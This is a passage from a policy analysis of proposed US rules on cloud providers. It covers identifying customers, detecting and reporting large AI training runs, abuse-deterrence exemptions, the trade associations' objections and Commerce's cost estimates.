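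The experiment involved one chip, whereas a large run uses tens of thousands. Recognition might be easier on that scale, because the chips tend to update the weights together, but the experiment did not test this. Providers would also need new equipment. The useful part of the signal lies below about 20,000 cycles a second, so capturing all of it takes some 40,000 readings a second, far more than ordinary data centre monitoring provides. The method does not rely on the chip's own reports, which an operator could falsify. This advantage matters more to a government inspector than to a provider, which normally controls its own meters.

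Using readings that the chips already produce would cost providers less. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses such readings. Researchers trained it on more than 1,400 recordings, over 100 hours in total, from 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to AI. They had disguised 59 of the 93 training jobs as something else, so the recordings included attempts at evasion as well as ordinary training.

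Collecting some signals can greatly slow the job being monitored. The same paper cites WAVE, another system from 2026, which identified inference jobs with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy by taking detailed measurements inside the chip. The measurements added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. No customer would accept that delay, though an inspector might use such a method on a short sample.

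*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) addresses the case where the observer can trust neither the computer nor the chip inside it. The method measures delays in calculation and memory access, which change when the chip is in heavy use. These delays are better evidence of how much work the chip is doing than of what kind. A cloud company seldom needs this method for its own machines, but a regulator might need it to inspect a developer's private data centre.

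Even 97 per cent accuracy could produce many false reports, because large training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 200 jobs big enough to check, of which ten are large training runs, and the classifier misses 3 per cent of training runs and wrongly flags 3 per cent of other jobs. It would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about six of the other 190 jobs, so more than a third of its alerts would be wrong. Measuring each job repeatedly over several weeks would remove random errors, but it would not help with an unusual kind of inference that always looks like training.

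For this reason, Heim and colleagues propose using the classifier as one check among several. The provider would first rule out customers whose hardware could not support a very large run, which is almost all of them. It would then ask the rest what they are doing and check their answers with the classifier. Staff would follow up if the classifier contradicted an answer or gave an unclear result. This fits well with Microsoft's suggestion, under which a report would do no more than start an investigation.

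A customer can try to defeat the classifier by using unusual number formats, adding network traffic or choosing less efficient methods, all of which waste computing time. If a disguise slowed training by 20 per cent, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost another $32 million to $48 million. A commercial developer would probably find it cheaper to let the provider report the run, but a government that wanted secrecy might well pay. Classifiers also go out of date as new chips and training methods change the signals.

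### Runs split between providers

A developer can avoid a threshold on total compute without disguising anything by splitting a training run between providers, because each provider sees only its own share. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100s from one provider for 20 days, then copies the partly trained model to a second provider and continues there for another 20 days. The full run uses about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but each provider supplies only about 6 × 10²⁵, so neither sees a run above the threshold.

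Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the speed of a customer's cluster as well as the total computing used. In this example, both providers would have noticed that the customer was renting a cluster with a maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, even though each served the customer only briefly. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and these traffic records can help. They are most useful when a developer trains in two places at once, because the two clusters must keep exchanging results. If the developer instead switches from one provider to another, it may need to move the model only once.

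They also argue that splitting a run between providers becomes impractical if the threshold is just above the largest existing models. Each new generation usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to use more than ten providers to stay below the threshold with each. Few companies can supply clusters of that size. The argument is persuasive for a developer that wants 10²⁷ operations, but one that wants 1.5 × 10²⁶ needs only two providers. A developer could also do half the training in its own data centre, where no provider would see it.

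Providers could close part of this gap by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. It would work only if the developer used the same name with both providers, or if both had checked who was behind the account. The problem is much smaller within a single company, which can add up a customer's use across all its data centres.

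### What the trade associations said

CCIA and ten other trade associations told Commerce in a joint letter that the AI reporting rule could not work in practice. They argued that providers "do not readily have access" to customer information "such as AI training practices or cybersecurity practices", which the rule would require them to collect and report.

Egan and Heim had written six months earlier that providers can easily work out each customer's total compute because they bill by the chip-hour, and Heim and colleagues made the same point in March 2024. Neither paper was a reply to the letter. The associations wrote mostly about what customers do in training rather than how much computing power they use, and they did not deny in the letter that providers know the amount.

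Biden's order required a report to contain at least the customer's identity and the existence of a training run. A provider that checked its customers' identities would know who the customer was. For a very large run, it could tell with fair confidence from the customer's order and the way the chips behaved that training was taking place, and it could ask the customer to confirm this. So the associations were wrong if they meant that a provider could not produce this minimum report.

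A cloud provider can't tell from its meters what data a developer used, how it tested the model or how well it protects the result. According to Heim and colleagues, nobody can currently verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider could ask the customer and pass on the answers, but it couldn't check them, and a customer with something to hide would have reason to lie.

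The letter also said that many member companies already use "behavior-based risk analysis" to detect abuse. A company that studies account behavior to find fraud already has some of the data, and probably some of the staff, it would need to look for training runs. But the tasks differ, because a large training run is normally a legitimate and very profitable order.

Providers know about some large training runs. Microsoft must have known the purpose of the supercomputer it built for OpenAI, and a sales team that designs a cluster of 20,000 chips will usually learn what the customer plans to use it for. It is less clear whether any provider flags training runs systematically, by comparing every customer's use with a threshold and alerting someone when it is crossed. The providers in the 2023–24 interviews said they collected the relevant signals to improve their service, which would make such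 a system possible but doesn't show that anyone had built one. The simplest version would need little new technology, because large cloud companies already let customers set spending alerts, and an alert for chip-hours could work in much the same way.

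## Reporting to government and cutting customers off

A cloud provider that learns a company in Seoul is training a large AI model has no general duty to tell the US government. The rule proposed in 2024 would have required the provider to report the training if the model met the Commerce Department's technical conditions, but the report alone would not have allowed Commerce to stop it. The provider can already cut off a customer who breaks the provider's terms.

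### What providers tell governments now

American investigators usually learn about a cloud customer by demanding the information from the provider. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out the legal process required for each kind of information. With a subpoena, which usually doesn't require a judge's approval, investigators can get the customer's name, address, telephone number, times of use, assigned network addresses, and "means and source of payment". They generally need a search warrant to read the files on a rented machine.

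The subpoena list closely matches the details that Commerce wanted providers to collect, including the phrase about payment. The purpose clause in AGORA's copy of the draft refers to helping with "law enforcement requests for such records". Investigators could already ask for a customer's name, and Commerce wanted that name to be accurate.

Heim and colleagues report that providers' privacy policies commonly allow them to share customer records in response to an enforceable government request. They also report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to compel Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Microsoft also runs email services, so many of those accounts probably had nothing to do with rented machines.

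The 1986 law also limits what a provider may volunteer to the government. A provider can hand over a customer's records in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or when it must do so to protect its own property, but it can't simply send a list of customers. The law has no obvious exception for reports that a Commerce regulation requires, so a customer might have used it to challenge the proposed AI reports. Providers could probably have avoided the problem by requiring customers to consent in their contracts.

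Providers have more freedom to share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a machine spreading malicious software. A 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits over such sharing if they first remove personal details unrelated to the threat. The law lapsed in October 2025, and Congress then revived it temporarily. Heim and colleagues found that providers also exchange records with other companies to prevent fraud. This sharing helps block attacks, but it often doesn't identify who rented the machine.

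Outside export controls, no American rule appears to require cloud providers to report routinely on their customers. However, a provider that finds child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and one that freezes or rejects a payment because of American sanctions must tell the Treasury within ten business days.

Banks must file a report when a customer's transactions look suspicious, generally within 30 days of noticing. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked in 2024 whether cloud companies should have to report "Red Flags" to it, meaning signs of possible malicious activity, but its draft rule did not include a general duty to do so.

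### Suspensions under a provider's own terms

A provider can suspend a customer without being ordered to. Amazon Web Services' standard agreement, for example, lets the company suspend customers who don't pay, or whose use of the service endangers others, may be fraudulent or could expose Amazon to liability. If a hacker broke into the Polish student's server and used it to attack a bank, her provider could switch it off the same day, even though she had done nothing wrong.

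Heim and colleagues describe cutting off accounts as widely used and highly feasible, because providers control both the machines and the software that grants access to them. A provider can also take a milder step, such as stopping one job or reducing the customer's computing power. But it can't reliably block a particular AI model, because finding the model would require looking at the customer's code or data.

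A provider loses little revenue by closing a small account. But the company in Seoul pays roughly $1 million to $1.4 million a day for its 20,000 chips, and its lawyers have probably negotiated the conditions for suspension. A provider would want to be very sure before cutting off such a customer on suspicion alone. If it did cut the company off, another provider could take the company on without learning why it had left.

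### The AI training report

AGORA's copy of the draft gives examples of transactions that providers would have had to report. In one, a foreign company agrees to train a model that meets the technical conditions on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in credits for its own computers, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model. Large cloud companies have funded AI developers in this way.

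A job could also become reportable after it had started. If an American company agreed to train a small model for a foreign client, and adjustments during training gave the company reason to believe the model would meet the conditions, it would have had to report the job then. If the company kept its machines in a building that someone else owned, the company, not the building's owner, would have had to file the report.

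The provider had 15 calendar days to report, counted from the transaction "occurring" or from its "knowledge" that the transaction had occurred. Commerce did not say which date applied if they differed. Counting from the transaction could make a provider late before it knew there was anything to report, so counting from knowledge seems the better reading. The draft also defined a transaction to include proposed transfers of value, so a provider might have had to report a deal that later fell through.

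Commerce would often have received the report before training began, because customers normally sign contracts for large clusters in advance. But suppose a customer with 100,000 H100 chips had said it was running a finished chatbot, and the provider did not realise until ten days into the run that the customer was training a model. If the provider then took its full 15 days to report, Commerce would receive the report on day 25 of a run that takes about 33 days.

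The reporting deadlines for foreign resellers conflicted. A reseller had 15 days after learning of a training run to report it to its American provider, and the provider had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. A reseller that learned of a run 20 days after the transaction could comply by reporting it on day 35, five days after the provider's deadline.

Each report had to include the identifying details described earlier, the ultimate beneficial owner, and the places the training request came from. It also had to estimate the number of operations, give the expected start and end dates, and describe the customer's training and cybersecurity practices. The cybersecurity part covered how the customer protected its model's weights, and any break-in or insider incident in the previous four years that gave someone unauthorised access to weights or source code.

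The trade associations' objection that providers lack such information is weaker than it looks for training practices. Commerce listed only one practice, in garbled wording that apparently refers to the model of AI chip used, and providers would know this because they supply the chips. The list was not complete, however, so Commerce could have asked for more.

On cybersecurity, a provider can only pass on what the customer says, but it would still have had to certify that the whole report was "true, correct, and complete". If it later learned that an answer was false, it would have had 15 days to file a correction. Commerce could have let the provider certify only what it knew itself and attach the customer's signed statement about the rest.

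The rule would also have required providers to answer any follow-up questions from Commerce within 15 days. A provider exempted from the identity checks because of its abuse deterrence program (ADP) would still have had to file AI reports.

### The yearly certification and the records

Providers would also have had to certify their customer identification program (CIP) to Commerce every year. A new provider would have had to file its first certification form before giving any foreign customer an account.

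The form was mainly about the provider, which had to describe its tools for checking identities and for detecting attacks and large training runs. The provider also had to say how many customers it had and how many of its employees worked in cloud services. It had to list its foreign resellers and say how many foreign beneficial owners it had and where they were. Each year it had to state that it had reviewed the program and updated it for new services and new threats. If it significantly changed its identity checks, it had to tell Commerce without waiting for the next form.

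Commerce's form asked about accounts held by foreign customers whose identity the provider had not verified, but not for a full list of foreign customers. For each of these accounts, the provider had to give the opening date, the steps it would take to verify the customer, and the date it would close the account if those steps failed. Requiring a closing date is hard to reconcile with the section on identity checks, which let a provider keep such an account open under additional monitoring. The provider also had to explain on the form how it would stop these customers from opening new accounts.

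The customers' names and other details would have stayed with the provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the two-year minimum for keeping these records so that investigators would have time to get them if they suspected an account of hosting an attack. The provider would have had to protect the records, for instance with encryption, and limit access to employees who needed them. It could still have shared threat information with other providers.

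Cloud companies already keep customer records for purposes such as billing and tax, so the record-keeping duty mostly extended current practice. A small host that deletes its access logs after a month would have had to keep them longer.

Commerce could request the provider's own written program, with the same ten-day deadline as for a reseller's, and could request an audit. If the program fell short, Commerce would explain how and set a reasonable time to fix it. Nothing like this appears to exist now for ordinary cloud customers.

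### Restrictions ordered by Commerce

The draft would also have let Commerce use "special measures" to prohibit American providers from serving particular foreign customers, or to set conditions for serving them. *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, a commentary in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes this power as the draft's most notable means of enforcement.

Commerce could use the power against a foreign person with a pattern of renting or reselling American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or against a whole country if a significant number of people there did the same. A measure against a country would apply to foreign persons located there, including those who had never attacked anyone. If Commerce took one against Poland, which is very unlikely, the student could lose her server, while an American living next door would keep his.

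The Secretary of Commerce could start an investigation independently or after a referral from another agency or a provider. When investigating a country, the Secretary had to weigh how many attacks came from there and whether it had a treaty with the United States on sharing evidence. When investigating a person, the Secretary had to consider the legitimate uses of the services and whether a milder step would be enough. The Secretary also had to consult the heads of other departments, including State, Defense and Homeland Security, and consider the cost to American providers.

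A provider would have learned of a measure mainly from the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, where the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would publish each decision. The draft did not require Commerce to write to every provider, though Commerce might have told one directly during an inspection. The provider would then have had to search its accounts for the named person, or for customers in the named country, and close or restrict those accounts. Because the search would have relied on the details the provider had collected, it would probably have missed a hacker who had signed up under another name.

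It is unclear how quickly providers had to act. According to the Bureau's introduction, a decision would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the regulation itself, no provider had to act until 180 days after the decision. The regulation also limited a measure to 365 days from the decision unless Commerce extended it. Without an extension, providers would have had to enforce a measure for only 185 days, and the hackers would have had six months to move before then. Providers could act sooner if they chose, since their own terms normally allow them to close accounts used for attacks.

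In the 2021 consultation, some commenters suggested borrowing from the Treasury's sanctions procedures, and the Bureau said it had looked at them. Sanctions usually bind American companies as soon as the Treasury lists someone, so the 180-day delay was a large departure. Others warned that the threat of these measures would send foreign customers to foreign providers, or doubted that the measures would work. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the government's goal but called the proposed solutions ineffective. The delay is a good reason to doubt the measures, at least where the target is a hacker who can change accounts in minutes. They might do more against a reseller, which has a business and customers to lose.

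The draft set out no way for a foreign customer to contest a special measure, though a provider facing a fine could petition Commerce.

Special measures also did not cover AI training as such. Heim and colleagues point out that Commerce would have had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later. After an inspection, however, Commerce could recommend steps to a provider, including steps to deal with the risk of foreign AI training. It could also review the transaction under its existing rules on technology from foreign adversaries, but those rules mainly concern what Americans buy from such countries, so they are a poor fit for a foreigner renting American machines.

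### Penalties and the "knowledge" standard

A provider that broke the rule could face a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If a provider failed to report a $160 million rental for a large training run, the maximum would be $320 million. Commerce had to explain a proposed penalty in writing, and the provider then had 30 days to object.

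Civil penalties did not depend on intent. Criminal penalties applied to those who broke the rule "willfully", which roughly means knowing that their conduct was unlawful. They faced fines of up to $1 million, and individuals also faced up to 20 years in prison.

The duty to file an AI report depended on the provider's knowledge, which the draft defined as in the export control rules. Large providers already follow that definition when they ship equipment abroad. But the Bureau's introduction said that a provider would break the rule if it failed to report a transaction that it "knows or should know" about. "Should know" could cover a careless provider, whereas the regulation's definition required at least awareness that such a transaction was highly probable. The regulation would have been binding, but a cautious provider might have followed the introduction's stricter wording.

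ChinaTalk argues that providers can't apply the reporting duty without a clearer technical definition that they can measure in advance. BSA similarly asked for predictable benchmarks. Both are right, because a provider can't know that it has a reportable customer until Commerce publishes the conditions.

Industry's complaints about liability came from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition and BSA, and concerned identity checks and resellers more than AI reports. The trade press reported no objection from Microsoft or Amazon to the 15-day deadline. Fifteen days is enough to send a customer's name and an estimate of its computing, but short for collecting four years of security history from a customer that may not want to provide it.

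### What researchers would have governments and providers do

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the government would write the high-risk profiles that trigger reports, giving it a more active role in choosing whom to look at. These reports would depend on who the customer was, while those under the 2024 draft depended on the model and on the customer being foreign. The government could also require providers to refuse particular customers, for instance by extending export controls so that companies on the Entity List needed a licence to rent compute above the threshold. A company that could not explain its funding might also lose access.

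They also want providers to record whom they refuse. The Commerce draft required providers to count failed identity checks, but its minimum records covered people buying the service. Providers had to keep those records for two years after an account was closed or last used, so someone who never got an account might leave no lasting record. Records of refusals would help investigators trace a company that tried one provider after another.

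Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say, and enforcing rules by limiting access. They treat reporting to government separately. In many cases they would have providers keep the information and release it only in response to a legal demand, reserving automatic reports for cases such as very large training runs.

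They would also let providers ask for proof before granting access. A developer planning a run above the threshold, for example, might have to show that it had notified the government before it could use the chips. The Commerce draft contained no such condition. They add that any power to halt training would need formal rules on who may use compute at a given scale, and a process for appeal.

| Role | Practice now | 2024 proposed rule | Extension or new? |
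|---|---|---|---|
| Securing | Providers protect buildings, machines and networks, well enough against opportunists but not against state-backed hackers | Protect identity records; report how AI customers protect their models | Protecting records is an extension; reporting on a customer's security is new |
| Record-keeping | Providers keep account, billing and usage records under their own policies | Keep identity records for at least two years after an account closes or goes unused | Mostly an extension |
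| Verifying | Providers check email and payment, and some study how customers use the machines | Verify foreign customers and owners; recognise large training runs | Usage analysis is an extension; most identity checks are new |
| Enforcing | Providers suspend accounts that break their terms, and refuse sanctioned customers | Carry out special measures; cut off resellers that don't comply | An extension, except for bans on whole countries over hacking |
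| Reporting, a separate duty | Providers answer legal demands and report certain events | File AI training reports and yearly certifications | New |

Bans on whole countries have a partial precedent in American embargoes, under which providers already refuse most customers in places such as North Korea. The rules for resellers were less strict for AI reports than for identity checks. If a reseller failed to report a training run, the provider first had to ask for proof that the reseller had fixed the problem, and had to suspend the service only if the problem continued.

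Heim and colleagues see a particular risk that a provider and an AI developer will file false reports together when they are the same company or close partners, because both gain from rapid progress. They suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. The Commerce draft let anyone report a violation to a government office but offered no reward, so an employee who knew that a provider was hiding a partner's training run would have had little to gain by reporting it. In 2022, Congress strengthened the rewards for people who report money laundering.

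## Abuse prevention as a substitute for identity checks

The large cloud companies' main counter-proposal was that providers watch what accounts do and act on signs of misuse, instead of checking identities at sign-up. They based this on the fact that a provider can suspend a misused account without knowing who opened it. If the Polish student's server starts attacking a bank, knowing her name would not help her provider switch it off any faster.

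### The companies' case

The companies argued that identity checks would fail against the most capable attackers. Microsoft cited "the sophistication of malicious threat actors", probably in the 2021 consultation, according to Inside Cybersecurity. At the same time, Google Cloud argued that its existing measures against abuse met the government's aims. In 2024, Amazon Web Services added that the rule would end up "diverting resources from effective efforts" against malicious activity, Friedman reported.

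Trade associations made the same argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer checks "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale" and asked the government to revise or rescind Trump's 2021 order. It wanted the government to codify good practice for detecting abuse and give companies incentives to follow it. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which ten other associations also signed, predicted that the Customer Identification Program (CIP) would "do little to address the national security concerns" behind the rule.

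The Internet Infrastructure Coalition briefly described the monitoring to Commerce, drawing partly on a 2021 filing by another trade body, the Information Technology Industry Council. Providers employ teams of specialists and run automated systems that compare an account's activity with its past behaviour. The systems use metadata, such as records of the activity's timing and volume, instead of the customer's files. If the Lisbon designer's server has sent a few megabytes a day for a year and suddenly sends thousands of times as much, the provider has a reason to investigate.

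Providers plausibly do all this, because abuse costs them money and other networks may block a host whose machines keep attacking them. How well the monitoring works is much harder to judge. The Coalition itself urged Commerce to work with industry on ways to evaluate these efforts, which suggests no accepted measure existed.

### The exemption in the 2024 proposed rule

The Department of Commerce offered to exempt a provider from the CIP if it had an approved abuse deterrence program (ADP).

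The provider had to begin by listing the Red Flags relevant to its own services, considering the kinds of account it offers, how customers open and use them, and its past experience of attacks. Commerce gave three categories of Red Flag: suspicious identity details, unusual activity on an account, and notices from victims, customers or the police. The provider then needed procedures for spotting and responding to them. It could watch the account more closely, contact the customer, accept only trusted methods of payment, close the account, notify the police, or decide that no response was necessary.

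The remaining requirements concerned management. The board or a senior manager had to approve the written program and stay involved in running it. The provider had to train staff, oversee its resellers and update the program as attacks changed. Commerce expected a program to match the provider's size and complexity, so a small host could have had a simpler one than Amazon's.

Much of this closely follows a 2007 federal rule that requires banks and other lenders to run programs against identity theft. That may explain some odd items on the list of responses, such as reopening an account under a new number. This helps a bank customer whose account a thief has used, and it would help a cloud customer whose server a hacker has taken over, but it does not help when the hacker is the customer.

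To apply, a provider had to describe its program to the Secretary in writing. The Secretary could ask for more information and had to consult the heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and of the intelligence agencies. The decision would depend on whether the program suited the provider's services, whether it could detect and respond to Red Flags, and whether the provider supervised its resellers effectively. The Secretary would also consider how much the provider cooperated with law enforcement and whether it took part in joint work with other companies.

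Commerce described cooperation with law enforcement as voluntary, but a provider that always insisted on a subpoena might have looked less deserving of an exemption. The provider would have had to weigh that risk against the 1986 communications law's limits on voluntarily disclosing customer records.

Commerce's draft was unclear about which requirements an exemption would remove. One paragraph removed the identity checks and the yearly certification. Another also removed government inspections, and the opening paragraph allowed an exemption from nearly everything except the AI training reports. An exemption that ended inspections would have left Commerce relying mostly on the provider's own yearly updates. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted the rule to go further, urged Commerce in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* to check proactively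 how well providers were applying both kinds of program.

Each foreign reseller needed its own finding. The Coalition asked Commerce to let a provider's exemption cover all its resellers. The request is more reasonable for abuse monitoring than for identity checks, because the provider runs the machines no matter who rents them. The provider can see an attack from a server the Kraków firm has resold, even if it can't tell which of the firm's customers is responsible.

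An exempt provider had to notify Commerce of significant changes and report on its program every year. Commerce could revoke the exemption "at any time". The Coalition and CCIA complained that the draft set no deadline for deciding applications and no procedure for contesting a revocation. CCIA therefore expected many companies to choose a CIP, which it considered ineffective, over an exemption they could not rely on. The Coalition also said the program's requirements were so extensive and vague that the program might be more burdensome than the identity checks.

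Some of these complaints are exaggerated. A large provider with a security team and an abuse desk already does most of what Commerce listed, and would mainly have had to document it and get a senior manager's approval. The complaint about revocation is fair, because the draft gave providers time to fix a faulty CIP but gave no such right to providers with an ADP. Commerce also left the exemption out of its cost estimates, which assumed that every company would write a CIP.

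### Sharing warning signs

If one provider's monitoring catches an attacker and closes the account, the attacker can open another elsewhere, and the second provider has no warning. Commerce therefore proposed to give credit to providers that joined a consortium for sharing data about malicious activity. Members would use privacy-preserving methods to learn from one another's records without handing them over. The consortium would also lend tools and expertise to smaller providers. Commerce did not say who would set it up or pay for it.

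Kelly and Saade, in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, worked out how such a body might operate after a year of discussions with providers and other experts. They recommend federated learning, among other methods. Each provider trains a detection model on its own accounts and shares only the adjustments to the model. A central system combines the adjustments and sends back an improved model. A small host could then recognise a pattern the first time it encounters it if Microsoft had already seen it many times, and no company would pass its customer records to a competitor.

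The proposed consortium would start with American providers of all sizes, then admit reputable foreign providers and later security companies. Under the proposal, government agencies would not have standing membership. This might reassure foreign customers who fear that the consortium would pass information to American intelligence, but it would also leave investigators dependent on members for leads. The work would begin with planning and informal cooperation, and shared software would come later.

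If foreign companies joined, the consortium would have an advantage over the CIP, which Commerce could not impose on them unless they resold American services. A consortium cannot compel anyone either, but a German host might join to receive the warnings.

### Three conditions for a usable exemption

*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), a letter from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology signed by Kelly, gave the most detailed outside analysis of the exemption. It recommended reversing the default, so that abuse deterrence would be the normal route and identity checks the exception. It conceded that the 2021 order constrained Commerce, which had to require identity checks but could grant exemptions. A complete reversal would therefore probably need a new order.

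The letter set out three conditions, which would have been useful even without a reversal.

The first was time, because Commerce expected providers to comply within a year of a final rule. A provider that spent ten months preparing an ADP and then failed to win approval would have had two months to build a CIP. The Institute proposed suspending the deadline during a good-faith attempt and giving the provider a full year if the attempt failed. The idea is sensible but needs an end date, which the letter did not propose. Without one, a provider could put off both programs for years by submitting weak applications.

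The Institute also wanted Commerce to state the minimum elements of an acceptable program. The draft listed elements mostly as broad headings. For example, Commerce required providers to detect unusual activity without specifying how quickly or on what share of their accounts. It also asked the public whether there were security practices, such as keeping system logs, that the Secretary could use as a standard. Until Commerce set that standard, providers could hardly judge whether their programs would meet it. The Institute accepted that the standard would have to change as attackers changed their methods.

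The Institute's third condition was due process before an exemption is revoked. Without it, a provider could lose its exemption and be in breach the same day for having no CIP. The Institute suggested giving providers a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem first. An exception for emergencies, such as a provider knowingly sheltering attackers, would answer Commerce's likely objection.

All three conditions would help providers, and the Institute consulted providers while developing its position. That doesn't make the position wrong, but the letter covered the reliability of the exemption in much more detail than how Commerce would find out that a program was failing. Commerce has not finalized the rule, so no provider has tested the process.

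### Whether identity checks deter attackers

The opponents relied mainly on a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the White House. According to the Coalition, the committee concluded that the identity checks in the 2021 order "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse of American infrastructure. It recommended developing a framework of best practices before considering identity checks.

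The committee also wrote that it "was not briefed on any rigorous studies" of policies that try to separate domestic from foreign abusers. The Coalition treated this as a reason to reject the rule. The lack of studies is a fair objection to an expensive regulation, but it isn't evidence that the regulation would fail. Nobody has shown that the companies' alternative, monitoring, works better.

Providers' public threat reports deal largely with break-ins to existing customers' accounts, and Google's regular reports on its cloud have repeatedly listed weak or missing passwords among the most common causes. An identity check at sign-up can't prevent these break-ins, because the customer who signed up was honest. Providers write the reports to help customers protect themselves, and the reports cover accounts that attackers open themselves in much less detail, so they can't show what share of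 abuse an identity check could prevent.

Attackers do rent machines. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which the US government attributed to Russian intelligence, the intruders worked through rented servers, mostly in the same country as the victim. The campaign became public in December 2020, about five weeks before Trump signed his order.

The closest thing to measured evidence comes from web addresses. In December 2009 the organisation that runs China's .cn addresses began requiring identity papers from people registering them. Spammers' use of new .cn addresses fell sharply, and many moved to Russian ones. Denmark's registry introduced identity checks in 2017, and the share of .dk shops suspected of selling counterfeits fell from nearly 7 per cent to well under 1 per cent. Both cases suggest that checks deter people who need many cheap registrations and that some of them go elsewhere.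 They provide little evidence about how checks would affect an intelligence service that needs only one server and can spend months preparing.

The Institute's letter made a similar argument, calling the checks "a mere inconvenience to sophisticated state actors". But capable attackers can also avoid notice by behaving well. Kelly and Saade, who favour monitoring, acknowledge that malicious accounts may sit idle for long periods or "behave in ordinary ways". Attackers' skill therefore weakens the case for monitoring as well as for identity checks. Volt Typhoon, the group CCIA cited as proof that identity checks would fail, is a poor example for the same reason, because it used hijacked routers that no cloud provider's abuse team monitors.

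CCIA and the Coalition also repeated the committee's warning that identity checks would expand the market in stolen identities, which would harm ordinary people. But attackers would buy stolen identities only if the checks forced them to, so the warning holds only if the checks make accounts more expensive to open. Even a small increase would add up for someone who goes through hundreds of accounts a month.

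The companies mostly judged identity checks by whether they would prevent attacks, but Commerce also wanted records that would help investigators after an attack. Monitoring can stop the student's server without showing who was using it. Even a false identity can help investigators if the same phone number or payment card links the account to twenty others, though it is unknown how often this would happen. The possible benefit to investigators doesn't remove the Institute's concern that a verified name could give providers a false sense of security.

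The table compares the two methods for five kinds of customer or attacker. The entries are judgements because nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Case | Identity check at sign-up | Abuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal who opens many accounts with stolen cards | Raises the cost of each account | Likely to notice, because the activity is fast and repetitive |
| Foreign intelligence officer with one quiet server | Unlikely to stop the officer; may leave a lead | Unlikely to notice until the server attacks someone |
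| Hacker who takes over an honest customer's server | No effect | The provider's main defence |
| Group that attacks through hijacked home routers | No effect | Little effect, unless it attacks the provider's own customers |
| Company that openly rents a large cluster to train a model | Shows who the company is, and perhaps who owns it | Nothing to notice |

### The customer who breaks no rules

Monitoring fails in the last case because the company in Seoul isn't doing anything a provider would call abuse. It signs a contract under its own name, pays its invoices and uses 20,000 chips for months. Commerce defined a Red Flag as a sign of possible "malicious cyber-enabled activities", and training a model is not such an activity. No victim complains, and the provider's sales team expects the heavy use. If someone later uses the finished model to write malicious software, it may be on another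 company's machines, long after the training has ended.

A provider would have to look for training runs deliberately, because a detector built to find hijacked servers flags behaviour that is unusual for the customer, and this customer said it would do a large training run.

A provider's good record of stopping cyberattacks does not show who is training models on its chips. Commerce seems to have understood this, because it did not let the exemption cover the AI training reports. CCIA noted this limit while criticising the exemption, but Commerce was right to impose it.

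Commerce left a gap between the two duties. A provider with an approved ADP would still have had to name a foreign customer and its owners in an AI report, but would have had no CIP for collecting and verifying those details or establishing which customers were foreign. The Seoul company's contract would supply most of the details, but probably not the owners. Ownership might be what the government most wanted to know about the Singapore start-up, which has a large Chinese shareholder.

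The Coalition proposed letting providers rely on the customer's own certificate about whether its model met Commerce's technical conditions. It argued that providers "have no way of knowing" when customers are training AI models. This is hard to reconcile with its confidence that providers can detect abuse from the way accounts behave, though providers can't measure a model's abilities from outside. A dishonest developer's certificate would be of little use unless the provider compared it with the size and pattern of the customer's use.

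The Center for AI Policy wanted Commerce to widen the reports to cover foreign customers whose cloud use could make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It cited a separate national emergency over weapons of mass destruction as the legal basis, so Commerce would not have had to present the danger as hacking. Abuse monitoring would help even less here, because a model trained on biological data can be small, and a laboratory training one for medicine would look much the same to its cloud provider as a laboratory training one to cause harm.

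Commerce could have closed most of the gap by limiting the exemption to accounts below a compute threshold. A provider with a good ADP could then have let the student keep her server without verifying her name, but would still have had to identify the Seoul company and its owners before giving it access to the chips.

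## Industry claims about cost, competition and privacy

Identity checks could do more harm than good even if they stop some attackers. Commenters told Commerce that the 2024 proposed rule would burden providers, drive customers abroad and expose personal data. Commerce published detailed figures for the burden on providers, and its critics responded with some of their own. The trade associations that predicted lost customers did not say how many.

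### What Commerce expected it to cost

The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would cost American providers between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. It divided the work into seven tasks and calculated the cost of staff time for each, using hourly rates of $118 for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. These rates are double the average wage, to allow for benefits and overheads. The table rounds the results and spreads one-off costs over ten years at a 7 per cent discount rate, while the $270,672 figure uses a 3 per cent rate.

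| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and understanding the rule | $3,000 | $400,000 |
| Writing a customer identification program (CIP) | $25,000 | $2.3 million |
| Checking new customers | $78,000 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the program | $97,000 | $72.8 million |
| Certifying it every year | $35,000 | $6.6 million |
| Explaining the rule to foreign resellers | $13,000 | $2.9 million |
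| Handling reports from resellers and on AI training | $26,000 | $15.2 million |
| Total | $277,000 | $171.7 million |

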